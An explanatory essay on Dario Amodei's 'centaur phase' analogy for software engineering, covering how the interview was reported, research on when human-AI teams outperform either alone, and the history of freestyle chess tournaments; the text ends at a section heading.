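# Dario Amodei's "centaur phase" analogy for software engineering

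## What Amodei said in the interview

In *Anthropic's Chief on A.I*, a New York Times podcast interview of 12 February 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that software engineering was already in its "centaur phase", a period in which an engineer and an AI system together outdo both the best engineers and the best AI. The use of "centaur" for a team of a human and a machine comes from chess, where people who had lost to computers began to play alongside them. Amodei said that demand for engineers might rise during this phase, but that the phase might end quickly and that he worried about what would come after it.

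Amodei started out as a biologist. He worked on computational neuroscience and then, at Stanford's medical school, on protein markers for cancer. He later became vice president of research at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, but left over differences about AI safety (Fortune, 2025). In 2021, he and six others founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude family of AI models. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October to sell shares to the public. It must therefore weigh its stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI, alongside its shareholders' returns.

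Anthropic also sells the kind of tool Amodei was talking about. Claude Code is a coding agent, an AI system that writes, runs, tests and changes software over many steps with little human input. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how such tools changed work inside the company. In the chatbot years, from about 2023, staff asked a model for snippets of code and copied them into a text editor. Later agents wrote and edited code on their own, sometimes whole files. The current ones also run the code and hand hours of work to other agents. For example, a programmer might ask an agent to fix a fault in a payment page. The agent will read the relevant files, make a change, run the tests, read the error messages and try again. The programmer then accepts the finished change, rejects it or returns it with comments.

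On the day the interview came out, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. It put its run-rate revenue (current sales projected over a full year) at $14 billion. Claude Code accounted for more than $2.5 billion of that, over twice its level at the start of January. Amodei therefore had a financial interest in the future he was forecasting, since nearly a fifth of his company's revenue came from a tool for software engineering. Readers of the technology forum Slashdot criticized him for this, one under the heading "Man selling software overstates its capabilities". His interest is a good reason to look for evidence from people who don't share it, but it doesn't show that he is wrong. He can also see how several hundred heavy users of these tools work, which most of his critics can't.

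The other machine in the comparison, a chess engine, is a simpler program. It looks ahead through possible sequences of moves, scores the positions they lead to, and picks the move with the best outcome it can find against good replies. Amodei's chess story starts in 1997, when Deep Blue, a chess computer built by IBM, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a match.

### The exchange

Ross Douthat, an opinion columnist at the New York Times, interviewed Amodei on his podcast *Interesting Times*. The conversation lasts about an hour, opening with what AI might do for medicine, economic growth and democracy, and turning to white-collar jobs after thirteen minutes. The Times published a full transcript, and StationLM's *Anthropic's Chief on A.I* (2026) includes a second one, made separately from the audio.

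Douthat brought up Amodei's earlier warnings about half of entry-level white-collar jobs and asked which professions were most vulnerable to "total AI disruption". He let Amodei choose the time horizon, offering five years or two years as examples.

Amodei said that AI's effects on jobs were hard to predict because the technology moves fast and unevenly. For AI to disrupt a job, it has to be capable of the work, and somebody has to get it into use inside a large bank or some other company, which he called a "messy thing". This second process, usually called diffusion, can lag well behind what the technology is able to do. In customer service, for example, an AI agent can in theory be much better than a person because it is more patient, knows more and treats cases more uniformly, but replacing people still takes time. He thought that a "country of geniuses in a data center", his phrase for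 something like a hundred million AI systems each working at the level of the best humans, might exist in one or two years, or perhaps five. He expected diffusion to be "a little slower", and thought that this made the effects on jobs harder to foresee.

Amodei described software as a case where the lag is short. He said the shift to models writing code had gone very fast within Anthropic, and he thought this was because of the developers, not because the models were inherently better at code. In his account, developers are used to rapid technological change, adopt things quickly, and are "socially adjacent to the AI world", so they notice what is happening in it. People in banking, manufacturing or customer service are further from that world. Six months earlier, he would have expected data entry, legal document review and the work of first-year financial analysts to go first. He still thought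 those were going fast, but that software might now go faster.

Another reason he gave was that models were not far from being able to do "a lot of it end to end", meaning whole tasks from request to working result with no human doing any part. This reason concerns capability and his remark about developers concerns diffusion, the two conditions he said a job must meet before AI disrupts it. He was saying that software is close to meeting both.

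Amodei's point about quick adoption was consistent with that week's news. The day after the interview, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s Codex and Anthropic’s Claude spark coding revolution* that engineers at major technology companies were saying they had stopped writing code after OpenAI and Anthropic released new coding models. But those developers are the closest to the AI companies, so their habits are weak evidence of how fast a bank's programmers will follow.

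Amodei then said that at first the model does only a piece of the engineer's work, and the engineer gets more done. Later, he said, the models do everything that engineers used to do, and the engineers "take a step up" and supervise the systems as managers. Fortune (2026) had reported in January that, by Amodei's account at the World Economic Forum in Davos, some engineers at Anthropic had already stopped writing code themselves and concentrated on editing what the models produced.

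Douthat then asked whether this was where the term "centaur" came in, with AI and engineer working together like a fused man and horse. Amodei said yes, and compared it to centaur chess. He said that after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, there was an era in which a human checking a chess AI's output could beat any human or AI playing alone. He thought that era "was 15 or 20 years long". In the exchange, it is said to have ended "just recently", and "then it's just the machine". For software, this would be the third step, with no engineer supervising. Amodei said his worry was "about that last phase".

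The human in Amodei's chess example checks the machine's output, which is much closer to the second step, where the engineer supervises, than to the earlier one, where the engineer hands over part of the job. Amodei didn't say whether the earlier step also counts as part of the centaur phase. The phase began in about 2023, by Anthropic's own chronology, if asking a chatbot for snippets counts, but it had barely started when he spoke if only supervision does.

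Amodei then turned to work in general. He said people point out that workers have adapted before, from farming to industry and from industry to knowledge work, but those moves took centuries or decades. He said the present one is happening over "low single digit numbers of years", and wondered how to get people to adapt fast enough. Douthat asked whether other professions, possibly including radiology, might stay in the centaur phase.

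### A length that became a date

Business Insider turned Amodei's remark about how long the centaur era in chess lasted into a statement of when it happened. Its story, excerpted in Briefly's *Anthropic's CEO says we're in the 'centaur phase' of software engineering*, said that "15 to 20 years ago" a human checking an AI's output could beat an AI or a human playing alone. Slashdot's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI and Software Engineers Are in 'Centaur Phase'* repeated this on 16 February.

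Counting back from 2026, "15 to 20 years ago" means roughly 2006 to 2011, and a reader learns nothing about how long the advantage held. It could have been a single season. Counting forward from Kasparov's defeat in 1997, an era of 15 or 20 years ends somewhere between 2012 and 2017. (That is a generous use of "just recently", so either the era began some time after the match or Amodei was being loose with his dates. The chess record will have to settle it.)

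The slip matters because Amodei contrasted a long era in chess with a phase in software that "may be very brief", and the misreport loses that contrast. Somebody who took chess as a guide to duration would expect human engineers to keep improving on the machines' work until about 2040 or later, but Amodei plainly expects a shorter phase. He takes the order of events from chess: the machine overtakes the human, the two together stay ahead of the machine alone for a while, and then the human stops adding anything. Chess doesn't explain why the software phase would be brief, and the only possible reasons in the interview are the pace of AI progress and developers' readiness to adopt it. Business Insider's version makes chess seem to support a short phase, because the whole episode sounds as if it came and went long ago.

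The same story was unclear about how chess's centaur era ended. A centaur era ends when an engine does as well alone as with human help. Business Insider wrote only that AI can now beat people "without that layer of human supervision", which Deep Blue had already done in 1997, when it beat the world champion with no human helping it choose moves at the board. Slashdot came closer, writing that machines had "surpassed that arrangement entirely".

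Small changes in the coverage also made Amodei sound more certain, or his claim sound broader, than in the interview. He said "I think we're already in our Centaur phase for software", but Business Insider's quotation leaves out "I think". Slashdot kept the "may" in its text but ended its headline with "But It Won't Last Long". StationLM's own summary, printed above its transcript, calls the centaur phase "likely" to be brief and extends the forecast from software to knowledge work in general.

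### How much he committed himself to

Amodei's firmest claim in the passage is that software is already in its centaur phase. If engineers and models together still do better than models alone, a company has every reason to keep its engineers. This makes one Slashdot commenter's objection weaker than it looks; the commenter asked why Anthropic had not replaced its own engineers if the tools are so good. The remaining question is whether engineers and models together really do better. Amodei was describing what he saw around him, and he offered no measurement of this in the interview.

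Amodei also says "I think" twice when recounting the chess history, once about Deep Blue and once about the length of the era, and he seems to be speaking from memory.

Amodei was even more tentative about the future. He said that, "if anything", demand for engineers "may go up", which reads more like a correction to people who assume the jobs are already vanishing than a forecast of a hiring boom. He gave no reason for it. One possible reason is that more productive engineers make software cheaper, so customers buy more of it, but whether they would buy enough more to keep engineers busy is an empirical question. He also said the centaur phase "may be very brief".

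Amodei did not say how long the centaur phase in software would last, or what number or share of programming jobs would disappear. Other figures in the conversation are easy to mistake for these estimates. The 50 per cent figure came from Douthat, who was recalling what Amodei had said about white-collar work in general. The "one or two years", or up to five, referred to when AI would reach the capability described as a country of geniuses. The "low single digit numbers of years" referred to the whole upheaval in work, which Amodei was comparing with the moves from farm to factory to office.

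Software is part of that upheaval, so it is reasonable to guess that Amodei expected its centaur phase to last a few years at most. At Davos he had talked of months before AI might handle most or all of the work. This is still a guess, because the time AI takes to transform a profession could be much longer or shorter than the time during which an engineer can still improve on the AI's work.

Amodei also did not say outright that machines will end up writing software alone. Business Insider reports that he added that the same transition would happen in software. In the transcript, he says that he worries about the final phase and that the current one may be short, and readers have to infer the rest from the chess comparison. The most consequential part of his argument therefore depends most on the analogy. Chess offers no evidence about the demand for engineers, and it suggests that the current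 phase will be long rather than short.

Stated as premises, and keeping his hedges where he put them, the argument is this:

1. Chess had an era in which a human working with an engine could beat any human and any engine playing alone.
2. Software engineering is in such a phase now.
3. Demand for software engineers may rise while the phase lasts.
4. The phase may be very brief.
5. It ends with the machine alone.

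## When a human and a machine together count as a centaur

Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025), in *Modeling the Centaur*, give a formal definition of the advantage that Amodei described in chess. A team has synergy if its expected result is higher than that of its best single member:

expected result of the team > max(expected result of the human, expected result of the machine)

"Expected" means averaged over many games or tasks, so a single rescue isn't enough for a pair to count as a centaur. Synergy is the size of the gap.

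Most talk of AI making people more productive uses an easier test, comparing a person who has AI with a person working alone. Suppose an engineer alone closes 50 of 100 support tickets correctly, a coding agent alone closes 80, and the two together close 75. The engineer closes 50% more tickets with the agent's help and can truthfully call it very useful, but the employer would do better using only the agent. The same distinction applies to research on chess. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) point out in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* that a study can show that people play better with a machine without showing any synergy.

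Whether an engineer and an agent count as a centaur also depends on what one measures. Together they might produce fewer faults than the agent alone but take ten times as long, which would make them a centaur for quality but not for speed. Amodei didn't say which measure he meant.

A centaur phase requires more than a human and a machine playing better together than either would alone. A beginner with an old chess engine may do that and still lose to the best engine of the day.

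### Supervisors and reverse centaurs

A human can supervise a machine without any synergy between them. An engineer who approves every change gets the same results as the agent alone, and one who rejects good changes gets worse results. The company may still want an engineer in that role because a law or a customer requires a named person to answer for the software. A profession could therefore keep its supervisors for years after its centaur phase ends.

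In *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Criticizing AI*, a December 2025 lecture, the science fiction writer Cory Doctorow uses "centaur" more loosely, for anyone a machine assists, including someone driving a car. He calls a person who assists a machine a "reverse centaur". His example is an Amazon delivery driver. Cameras track the driver's eyes and mouth, and the driver is in the van because it can't drive itself or carry a parcel to the porch.

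Doctorow distinguishes centaurs from reverse centaurs by who decides how to use the machine. In *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox*, he describes a freelance writer whose name was on nearly all of a 64-page newspaper supplement, including a summer reading list full of books that didn't exist. The job would once have taken a team of writers and fact-checkers. The freelancer had no time to check what the AI wrote and, in Doctorow's view, was there to take the blame for it.

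This distinction is separate from synergy, and a pairing can pass one test while failing the other. The driver and the van deliver parcels that neither could deliver alone, so they pass the synergy test however miserable the job is. A programmer who freely chooses a tool and enjoys using it may still get worse results than the tool would alone. Doctorow's prediction that companies will fire many programmers and leave the rest to review AI-written code is mainly about power and working conditions, and it could come true whether or not the reviewers improve the code.

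His argument that people can't stay alert for things that rarely happen does bear on synergy. Airport screeners are very good at spotting water bottles, which they see all day, but they miss the guns that government testers smuggle through. If he is right, a reviewer will catch a smaller share of an agent's mistakes as they become rarer.

### Choosing between two players

Shoresh and Loewenstein studied how a team achieves synergy. They started from the freestyle chess tournaments of 2005 to 2008, where centaurs did well even though the engines were already stronger than any human. They suspected that the human contributed partly by knowing when to trust the engine, and they built a simulated team to isolate that skill.

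The team paired Maia, a chess model that learned from human games and plays at the level of a strong amateur, with Leela, an engine that learned entirely by playing against itself. Neither looked ahead through possible continuations. When both proposed the same move, the team played it. Otherwise, a third program, the "manager", chose between the two moves. Each team played 1,000 games against another engine, Stockfish, from 500 opening positions, once with each colour. A win counted as one point and a draw as half, so a score of 0.5 means the team was level with its opponent.

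| Who chose the moves | Average score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.3515 |
| Maia alone | 0.3995 |
| Team, expert engine as manager, shallowest search | 0.4775 |
| Team, expert engine as manager, best result with deeper search | 0.501 |
| Team, trained manager | 0.5435 |
| Team, near-perfect chooser | 0.799 |

Picking at random gave a score between Maia's and Leela's, so the synergy came from how the choices were made rather than from mixing two styles of play.

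The expert manager was a strong version of Stockfish that scored both moves and took the better one. Making it search more deeply hardly helped. At its deepest setting it would have scored 0.942 if it had played the games itself, yet it got only about 0.50 out of the team. Shoresh and Loewenstein put this down to a "curse of knowledge". The expert values a move as though it were going to play the rest of the game, and so it picks moves that need a follow-up which Maia and Leela won't find. (Anyone who actually had this manager would sack the team and let it play. The experiment is about the skill of choosing and isn't a recipe for a good team.)

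The trained manager started with no knowledge of chess. It was given the position but not the two proposed moves, and it learned from the results of games which player's move to choose. Shoresh and Loewenstein found that the network gave extra weight to pieces under attack but not to the squares involved in the proposed moves. It seems to have learned what kinds of position suit each player. They couldn't reduce this pattern to a rule of thumb. No single feature of the board, such as the number of pieces or the safety of the king, made much difference, and a simple weighted sum of such features produced a manager that always chose the same player.

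The near-perfect chooser played out the rest of the game from each of the two moves, against an exact copy of the opponent, and chose the move that led to the better result, which nobody can do in a real game. Its score shows how much synergy was possible, and the other managers achieved less than half of it.

Shoresh and Loewenstein then kept Maia unchanged and paired it with three successively stronger versions of Leela, strengthening the opponent to match. With the first version, the expert and the trained manager both still outperformed Leela alone, and the expert now did better than the trained manager. With the second and third, neither produced synergy, but the near-perfect chooser still did, even with the strongest Leela.

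A much weaker partner is seldom right when the two disagree. Maia could still help, but only in a few important positions, and the near-perfect chooser rarely let it choose the move. A realistic manager has to recognise those positions among the many where following Maia would be a mistake, and it has few examples to learn from. If it can't tell them apart, its best policy is to always follow Leela, in which case Maia adds nothing.

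This result is the most useful for thinking about how a centaur phase ends, because the human-like player didn't get worse and still had good ideas, but they became too hard to pick out. The experiment is still a simulation. Maia matches human moves only a little more than half the time, and real players can question an engine, test a line with it or combine two plans. The experiment also leaves out the kind of work an engineer does when rewriting half of an agent's change.

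### When checking helps

Reviewing a machine's work is simpler to analyse than choosing between two players, since only the machine makes a proposal. The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. The machine is right with probability *p*. The human repairs a share *c* of its errors and spoils a share *f* of its correct answers. Together they are right with probability

*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*c*

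This is greater than *p*, the machine's own accuracy, only if the repairs outnumber the spoiled answers, which means that

*f* < *c*(1 − *p*)/*p*

Suppose the human repairs half of the machine's errors. Out of 1,000 tasks, a machine with *p* = 0.80 gets 200 wrong, and the human repairs 100. The pair does no worse than the machine alone as long as the human spoils at most 100 of the 800 correct answers, or 12.5 per cent. A machine with *p* = 0.99 gets ten wrong and the human repairs five, so the limit falls to five of 990 correct answers, or about 0.5 per cent. The last column below shows the results for a checker who always repairs half the errors and spoils 5 per cent of the correct answers.

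| Machine alone | Most the human can spoil | Machine with this checker |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12.5% | 86.0% |
| 90% | 5.6% | 90.5% |
| 95% | 2.6% | 92.8% |
| 99% | 0.5% | 94.6% |

The checker is equally skilled in every row. Their checking improves the machine's results until its accuracy passes about 91 per cent, and makes them worse after that. The pair's results keep rising from row to row, so an engineer who compared this year's work with last year's would see steady progress, and would have to test the machine alone to find out that the centaur phase was over.

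If Doctorow is right about vigilance, *c* falls as errors become rare, and the limit on *f* tightens faster. To stay within it, a reviewer who catches one error in ten at *p* = 0.99 can spoil only about one correct answer in a thousand. In software, though, an engineer who breaks working code will often see a test fail and undo the change, which should keep *f* lower than in work where nobody learns the right answer until much later.

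Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a general version of the inequality. It applies when the machine is the more accurate partner and the human never overturns an answer on which both agree. The pair is then more accurate than either partner alone only if the human is right more often than wrong when overriding the machine. Real values for these quantities come from seven medical studies they examined, in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and made a final decision. The pair beat both partners in the three studies where the clinicians alone were more accurate than the AI, but in none of the four where the AI was more accurate.

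Two of the studies are easy to compare because the doctors working alone were right about 76 or 77 per cent of the time in both. In one, radiologists read knee scans with a simulated AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. By Campagner and colleagues' counts, the final decision was right in 66 per cent of the cases the AI got wrong, but wrong in 20 per cent of those it got right. The pair was right 77 per cent of the time, less often than the AI alone. To beat the AI, the pair had to get fewer than about 16 per cent of those latter cases wrong. In the other study, specialists judged video clips of growths in the bowel with an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. They corrected a smaller share of its errors, 42 per cent, but rejected only 5.5 per cent of its correct answers, and the pair was right 80 per cent of the time.

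Campagner and colleagues call the pattern in the four failures a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. The knee scans don't fit that description very well, because the radiologists often overruled the AI. They stuck to their own reading against it 440 times and were right in only 202 of those cases.

*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, a 2025 study of lie detection, reports a larger loss. People guided by a model that was 90 per cent accurate reached only 76 per cent accuracy. They must have overruled at least 15 per cent of the model's correct answers, and more if they corrected any of its errors.

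One way to combine a human and a machine is to show people only the cases the machine is unsure about. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the model GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people recruited online. The model alone was right 68.9 per cent of the time, and the combination 69.3 per cent. The humans were right and the model wrong on only 8.9 per cent of the questions, so picking the correct answer whenever either had it would have scored about 78 per cent. The method missed nearly all of that gain because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

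Having a person and an AI work separately at first may help. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared the usual arrangement, where a person sees the AI's advice before deciding, with one where both first judge each case independently. The second was more accurate across ten datasets, from medical diagnosis to misinformation. An engineer could do the same by writing each change before looking at the agent's version, but that would lose most of the time the agent saves.

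The centaur phase can also end because review takes too long, even if it still improves accuracy. Suppose a careful reviewer repairs half of the errors, introduces none and spends 15 minutes on each task. At *p* = 0.80, the reviewer corrects one task in ten, which takes two and a half hours of review per correction. At *p* = 0.99, the reviewer corrects one task in 200, and each correction takes 50 hours. That may be worthwhile for a fault in a payment system, but hardly anyone would spend that long on a misplaced button. The pair would still count as a centaur on the strict test of accuracy, but most employers would have stopped paying for the reviewer.

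### What experiments have found on average

Before coding agents were common, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments. The studies dated from January 2020 to June 2023 and reported results for the human alone, the AI alone and the two together, which a proper test of synergy requires. To combine tasks with different scoring, the researchers expressed each difference as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

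On average, the human-AI pairs did better than humans alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two partners working alone (*g* = −0.23).

The average combines very different results. When the human was better than the AI, the pair did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same set-up for several tasks. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the pair 69 per cent. When it was to identify birds from photographs, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the pair 90 per cent. The AI was equally accurate on both tasks, so the difference must come from the people. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust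 themselves.

The kind of task also mattered. The estimate was negative when pairs had to choose from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27) and positive when they had to create something open-ended, such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19), though the positive estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero. Programming looks more like creation, so this is mildly encouraging for Amodei's claim. However, the positive estimate rests on 34 comparisons, and approving or rejecting a finished code change is closer to choosing from fixed options.

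The same three researchers have since updated the work for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find and read the studies. By 26 October they had 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. As before, pairs beat humans alone (*g* = 0.53) but fell short of the better partner alone (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 of the comparisons included the AI working alone, so more than nine in ten cannot show whether the pair was a centaur. The update also covers only peer-reviewed work, so most of the models studied were well behind those in use when it came out.

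Pairs in the update did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as something to investigate further, because the studies that divided the work may differ in other ways. But it is plausible that dividing the work helps in software. An engineer who decides what to build and leaves the coding to an agent contributes something that the checking inequality doesn't count, and might still contribute it after reviewing the code is no longer worthwhile.

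Conversation between the human and the machine may also matter. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data from 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in dialogue with a model. People alone got 55.5 per cent right and GPT-4o alone got 71 per cent, and the two together did better than either. The headline gain of 24 percentage points compares the pair with the human alone, which is an easier standard than beating the model. Riedl and Weidmann also examined older experiments in which the AI gave its advice once and couldn't be questioned. In those, the pairs did worse than people alone on every question that the AI got wrong.

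Working with a coding agent is much more like the dialogue, since the engineer can object and the agent can try again. But GPT-4o, a model from 2024, got 29 per cent of those questions wrong. A partner who corrected half of its errors could have spoiled a fifth of its correct answers without lowering the overall score.

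## How long human-computer teams stayed ahead in chess

Kasparov lost to Deep Blue in May 1997 by 3.5 points to 2.5. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, he later recalled the idea that followed, which was that a player could partner with a computer instead of fighting it, and the pair might play at a higher level than ever before. He named this form of the game advanced chess and tried it in León, Spain, in June 1998 against the grandmaster Veselin Topalov. Each had an hour per game and a computer running the engine Fritz 5, and the six games ended 3–3. Viswanathan Anand won the next three León events, then lost to Vladimir Kramnik in 2002.

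If the centaur era began soon after Deep Blue, it began with the matches in León. Those matches can't show that a centaur beat a lone engine, because no lone engine took part. The players also divided the work the opposite way from Amodei's description. A León player typically thought of a plan and then had the engine check it for blunders. That made sense when the best grandmasters were still about level with the best engines. Kramnik drew an eight-game match with Deep Fritz in 2002, and Kasparov drew matches with two other programs in 2003. A grandmaster and an engine of similar strength but very different weaknesses would probably have done better together than either one alone.

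Computers soon overtook the best human players. In June 2005 Hydra, a purpose-built chess machine in Abu Dhabi, beat Michael Adams, the world number seven, 5.5–0.5. In late 2006 Deep Fritz beat Kramnik, then world champion, 4–2. By then the human was the weaker member of any team with a top engine, and it was no longer obvious that the human helped.

### Two amateurs and a lesson

The PAL/CSS freestyle tournaments put this to the test. The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight of them between 2005 and 2008, on the internet server of the company ChessBase. Anyone could enter, alone or in a team, with any help they liked, or could leave an engine to play by itself. (The name has since passed to a different game, whose world title Magnus Carlsen won in 2026, according to the international chess federation FIDE (2026).)

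Engines playing alone did badly in the first event. ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) reported that six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players with computers. Only one was a lone engine, and a grandmaster with a weaker computer outclassed it. Two versions of the chess computer Hydra, one of them playing without human help, failed to reach the quarter-finals, less than three weeks before Hydra decisively beat the grandmaster Michael Adams.

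The last quarter-finalist, a team called ZackS, won the tournament. Spectators assumed that the team included a grandmaster, and a rumour spread that he was Kasparov. ChessBase revealed in *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) that the team was two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton (US rating 1685) and Zackary Stephen (1398). Grandmasters are usually rated around 2500 or higher. Cramton and Stephen used three ordinary computers. In the final they won 2.5 to 1.5 against the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who had a strong colleague and computers of his own.

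Stephen and Cramton (2005), in *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth*, explained how they chose their moves. They usually picked three or fewer candidates, from their own experience or from what the engines agreed on. Each then explored different lines, and when one of them found a strong one, they examined it together and compared the engines' evaluations, mostly those of Shredder and Fritz. They had studied how each engine evaluated particular kinds of position.

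They had also prepared their openings thoroughly. In the game that decided the final, they used a move that Stephen had found in a correspondence game some months earlier. He had tested the opening in hundreds of games against engines. By then they had gained time on the clock, while Dobrov was spending minutes on each move. At move 23 nearly every engine recommended a quiet pawn move, but they moved their queen, reasoning that Dobrov would have to misplace his queen before he could advance in the centre.

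Kasparov drew a famous lesson from this. Los Thunderlads' *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess* quotes his conclusion that weak players with a machine and a "better process" could outdo a powerful computer playing by itself. He found it more surprising that they could also outdo strong players who worked with their machines less effectively.

That is a lot to conclude from one tournament, and ZackS didn't keep winning. In the qualifying stage of the sixth event, in June 2007, the ZackS account scored four points out of eight and came 54th of 112. The part of the lesson about strong humans held up better. *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) reports that none of the grandmasters in that stage qualified for the final. Being very good at chess was not enough, but amateurs with a good method didn't reliably beat everyone else either, and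 engines playing without humans were becoming a serious threat to both.

### Did an engine ever win by itself?

Much of the surviving information about these events comes from Arno Nickel, a correspondence chess grandmaster who played in them, reported on them and later ran a freestyle tournament. He promoted the format, so he had some reason to want the humans' contribution to matter, but he reported the engines' successes in detail.

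The first big success for an engine playing without human help came in 2006. *Freestyle tournament* (Nickel, 2006) describes how Vigi Varkey, a programmer unknown in chess, won the second event's qualifying stage by letting the engine Rybka play unaided on an ordinary PC. It scored 7.5 out of 8, a point and a half ahead of a field that included nearly 100 centaurs. The organisers had cut the thinking time from 60 minutes a side to 45, and the extra time per move from 15 seconds to 5. Nickel suspected that this favoured engines, because even a grandmaster needs time to find a plan that isn't too risky against a computer.

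A year later, with the longer time restored, a lone engine again won a qualifying stage: Mission Control, a copy of Rybka running on 32 processors. Half of the ten finalists were engine-only entrants. Mission Control came sixth in the final, and Nickel (2007), in *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, reports that centaurs took the first four places. One of these centaurs, Dennis Breder, intervened in only two of his nine games and still finished half a point behind the winner.

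The champions were as follows.

| Event | Winner | Kind of entrant |
|---|---|---|
| 1st PAL/CSS, 2005 | ZackS | Centaur |
| 2nd, 2006 | Zor_champ (Hydra) | Unclear |
| 3rd, 2006 | Rajlich | Centaur |
| 4th, 2006 | Xakru | Centaur |
| 5th, 2007 | Flying Saucers | Centaur |
| 6th, 2007 | Rajlich | Centaur |
| 7th, 2007 | Anson Williams | Centaur |
| 8th, 2008 | Eros Riccio | Centaur |
| Freestyle Battle, 2014 | Intagrand | Centaur |
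| Ultimate Challenge, 2017 | Zor | Engine alone |

Sources conflict on whether Hydra won the second of the eight PAL/CSS events without human help. Before the final, ChessBase counted four pure engines among the eight finalists, a count that is correct only if it includes Hydra. Yet Nickel wrote in June 2007 that an engine-only champion would be a first. Perhaps Hydra's operators stepped in during the final, which would make both statements true. If they didn't, an engine won alone, and the phrase "any A.I. system alone" was already too strong in 2006. Even so, human-led entries won at least seven of the eight events, against fields in which engines playing alone had a full opportunity to win.

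### What the humans were doing

Amodei described a human checking an engine's output. The strongest centaurs did that, but they also made decisions before the engine produced any, starting with which opening to play.

An engine plays its first moves from a "book" of stored, prepared lines and then has to calculate its own. In the first round of the 2007 final, the team Flyingfatman led Mission Control into a well-known line of the Sicilian Defence and then, on move 21, played a fairly new move that took the engine out of its book. The engine kept playing quickly, and three moves later it was in serious trouble because White's attack depended on a sacrifice too many moves ahead for it to calculate. This limit is called the engine's "horizon", and Stephen and Cramton also named getting past it as one of their strengths.

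A lone engine is also predictable. *Portrait of Alvin Alcala* describes how Alcala, the 2014 runner-up, prepared for an opponent whose engine played automatically. Another player had already beaten that engine in the French Defence, so Alcala chose a line of the same opening that he thought engines handled badly.

Later in the game, the humans chose which engine to trust and which lines it should examine. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) describes a player who got this wrong. In the ninth round, Erdogan Günes had a winning queen check but traded queens instead, because several engines scored both moves as roughly level. His opponent had already noticed the check in Komodo's analysis. When Nickel tested the position later, Houdini took 80 minutes to rate the check even slightly higher, whereas Stockfish took three. After someone entered the first few moves of the line by hand, Stockfish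 found the follow-up, a surprising rook sacrifice, in about half a minute.

A centaur who knew which program to trust in such a position, or who pushed a program a few moves down the right path, could get far more out of the same computers. This role is closer to directing an investigation than to checking an answer. It also gave people more ways to hurt their team's play. Nickel lists mistyped moves, misread evaluations and lost time among the centaurs' weaknesses. An engine playing alone lost no time to a human operating it, and it could calculate without interruption while its opponent was thinking.

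### Regan's comparison of 850 performances

Tournament results also depend on pairings, hardware and crashed connections. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, compared the quality of the moves themselves. His *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, based on an engine released in August 2013, covers 850 performances from the PAL/CSS events, each with at least 100 moves. It compares them with 849 performances by engines alone, of which 425 came from international computer competitions of the same years and 424 from matches by CEGT, a group that tests engines against one another.

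The engine Stockfish 4 evaluated every move, and Regan ranked the performances by how often the player chose the move it rated best. If two groups are equal in size and quality, each should fill about half of the top places. Freestyle entrants took 8 of the top 10, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100.

He also ranked them by average error, meaning how much worse Stockfish rated the player's moves than its own. He measured both the raw error and a version that scaled down errors in lopsided positions, where players tend to make bigger ones. The freestyle entrants came out slightly behind on both measures.

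The centaurs' high agreement with Stockfish doesn't directly measure their strength. If two moves are equally good, a player who picks the one Stockfish ranks lower gets no credit. A team that consults three engines and plays the consensus move will also tend to match a fourth engine, whether or not its humans have added anything. This problem was worse in Regan's earlier study in 2010, because he used Rybka 3 to evaluate the moves and many of the freestyle teams had used older versions of Rybka. Stockfish didn't exist under that name during most of those tournaments, though an ancestor of it did.

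Average error is a more useful measure because it weights mistakes by their size, but it has other weaknesses here. Low error is easier to achieve in quiet positions, so a centaur that deliberately steers an engine into complicated ones can look worse while improving its chances of winning. Stockfish rarely spent more than 20 seconds evaluating a move, less time than the players spent, and if a team saw further than Stockfish, its best moves could count as mistakes. Regan compares his method to a net that can measure the density of particles in water even though most of them slip through. That is fair when the same share slips through from both groups, but it is hard to be sure of that here.

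The lone engines' lower error was measured in the CEGT matches, where they had two hours for their first 40 moves. The freestyle players had between 45 and 90 minutes for the game, plus five to 30 seconds a move, so thinking time may explain some of the difference. Together, the measures show that the best freestyle play was in the same class as the best engine play of its day, and quite possibly better, but they don't show how large any lead was.

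### The lead shrinks

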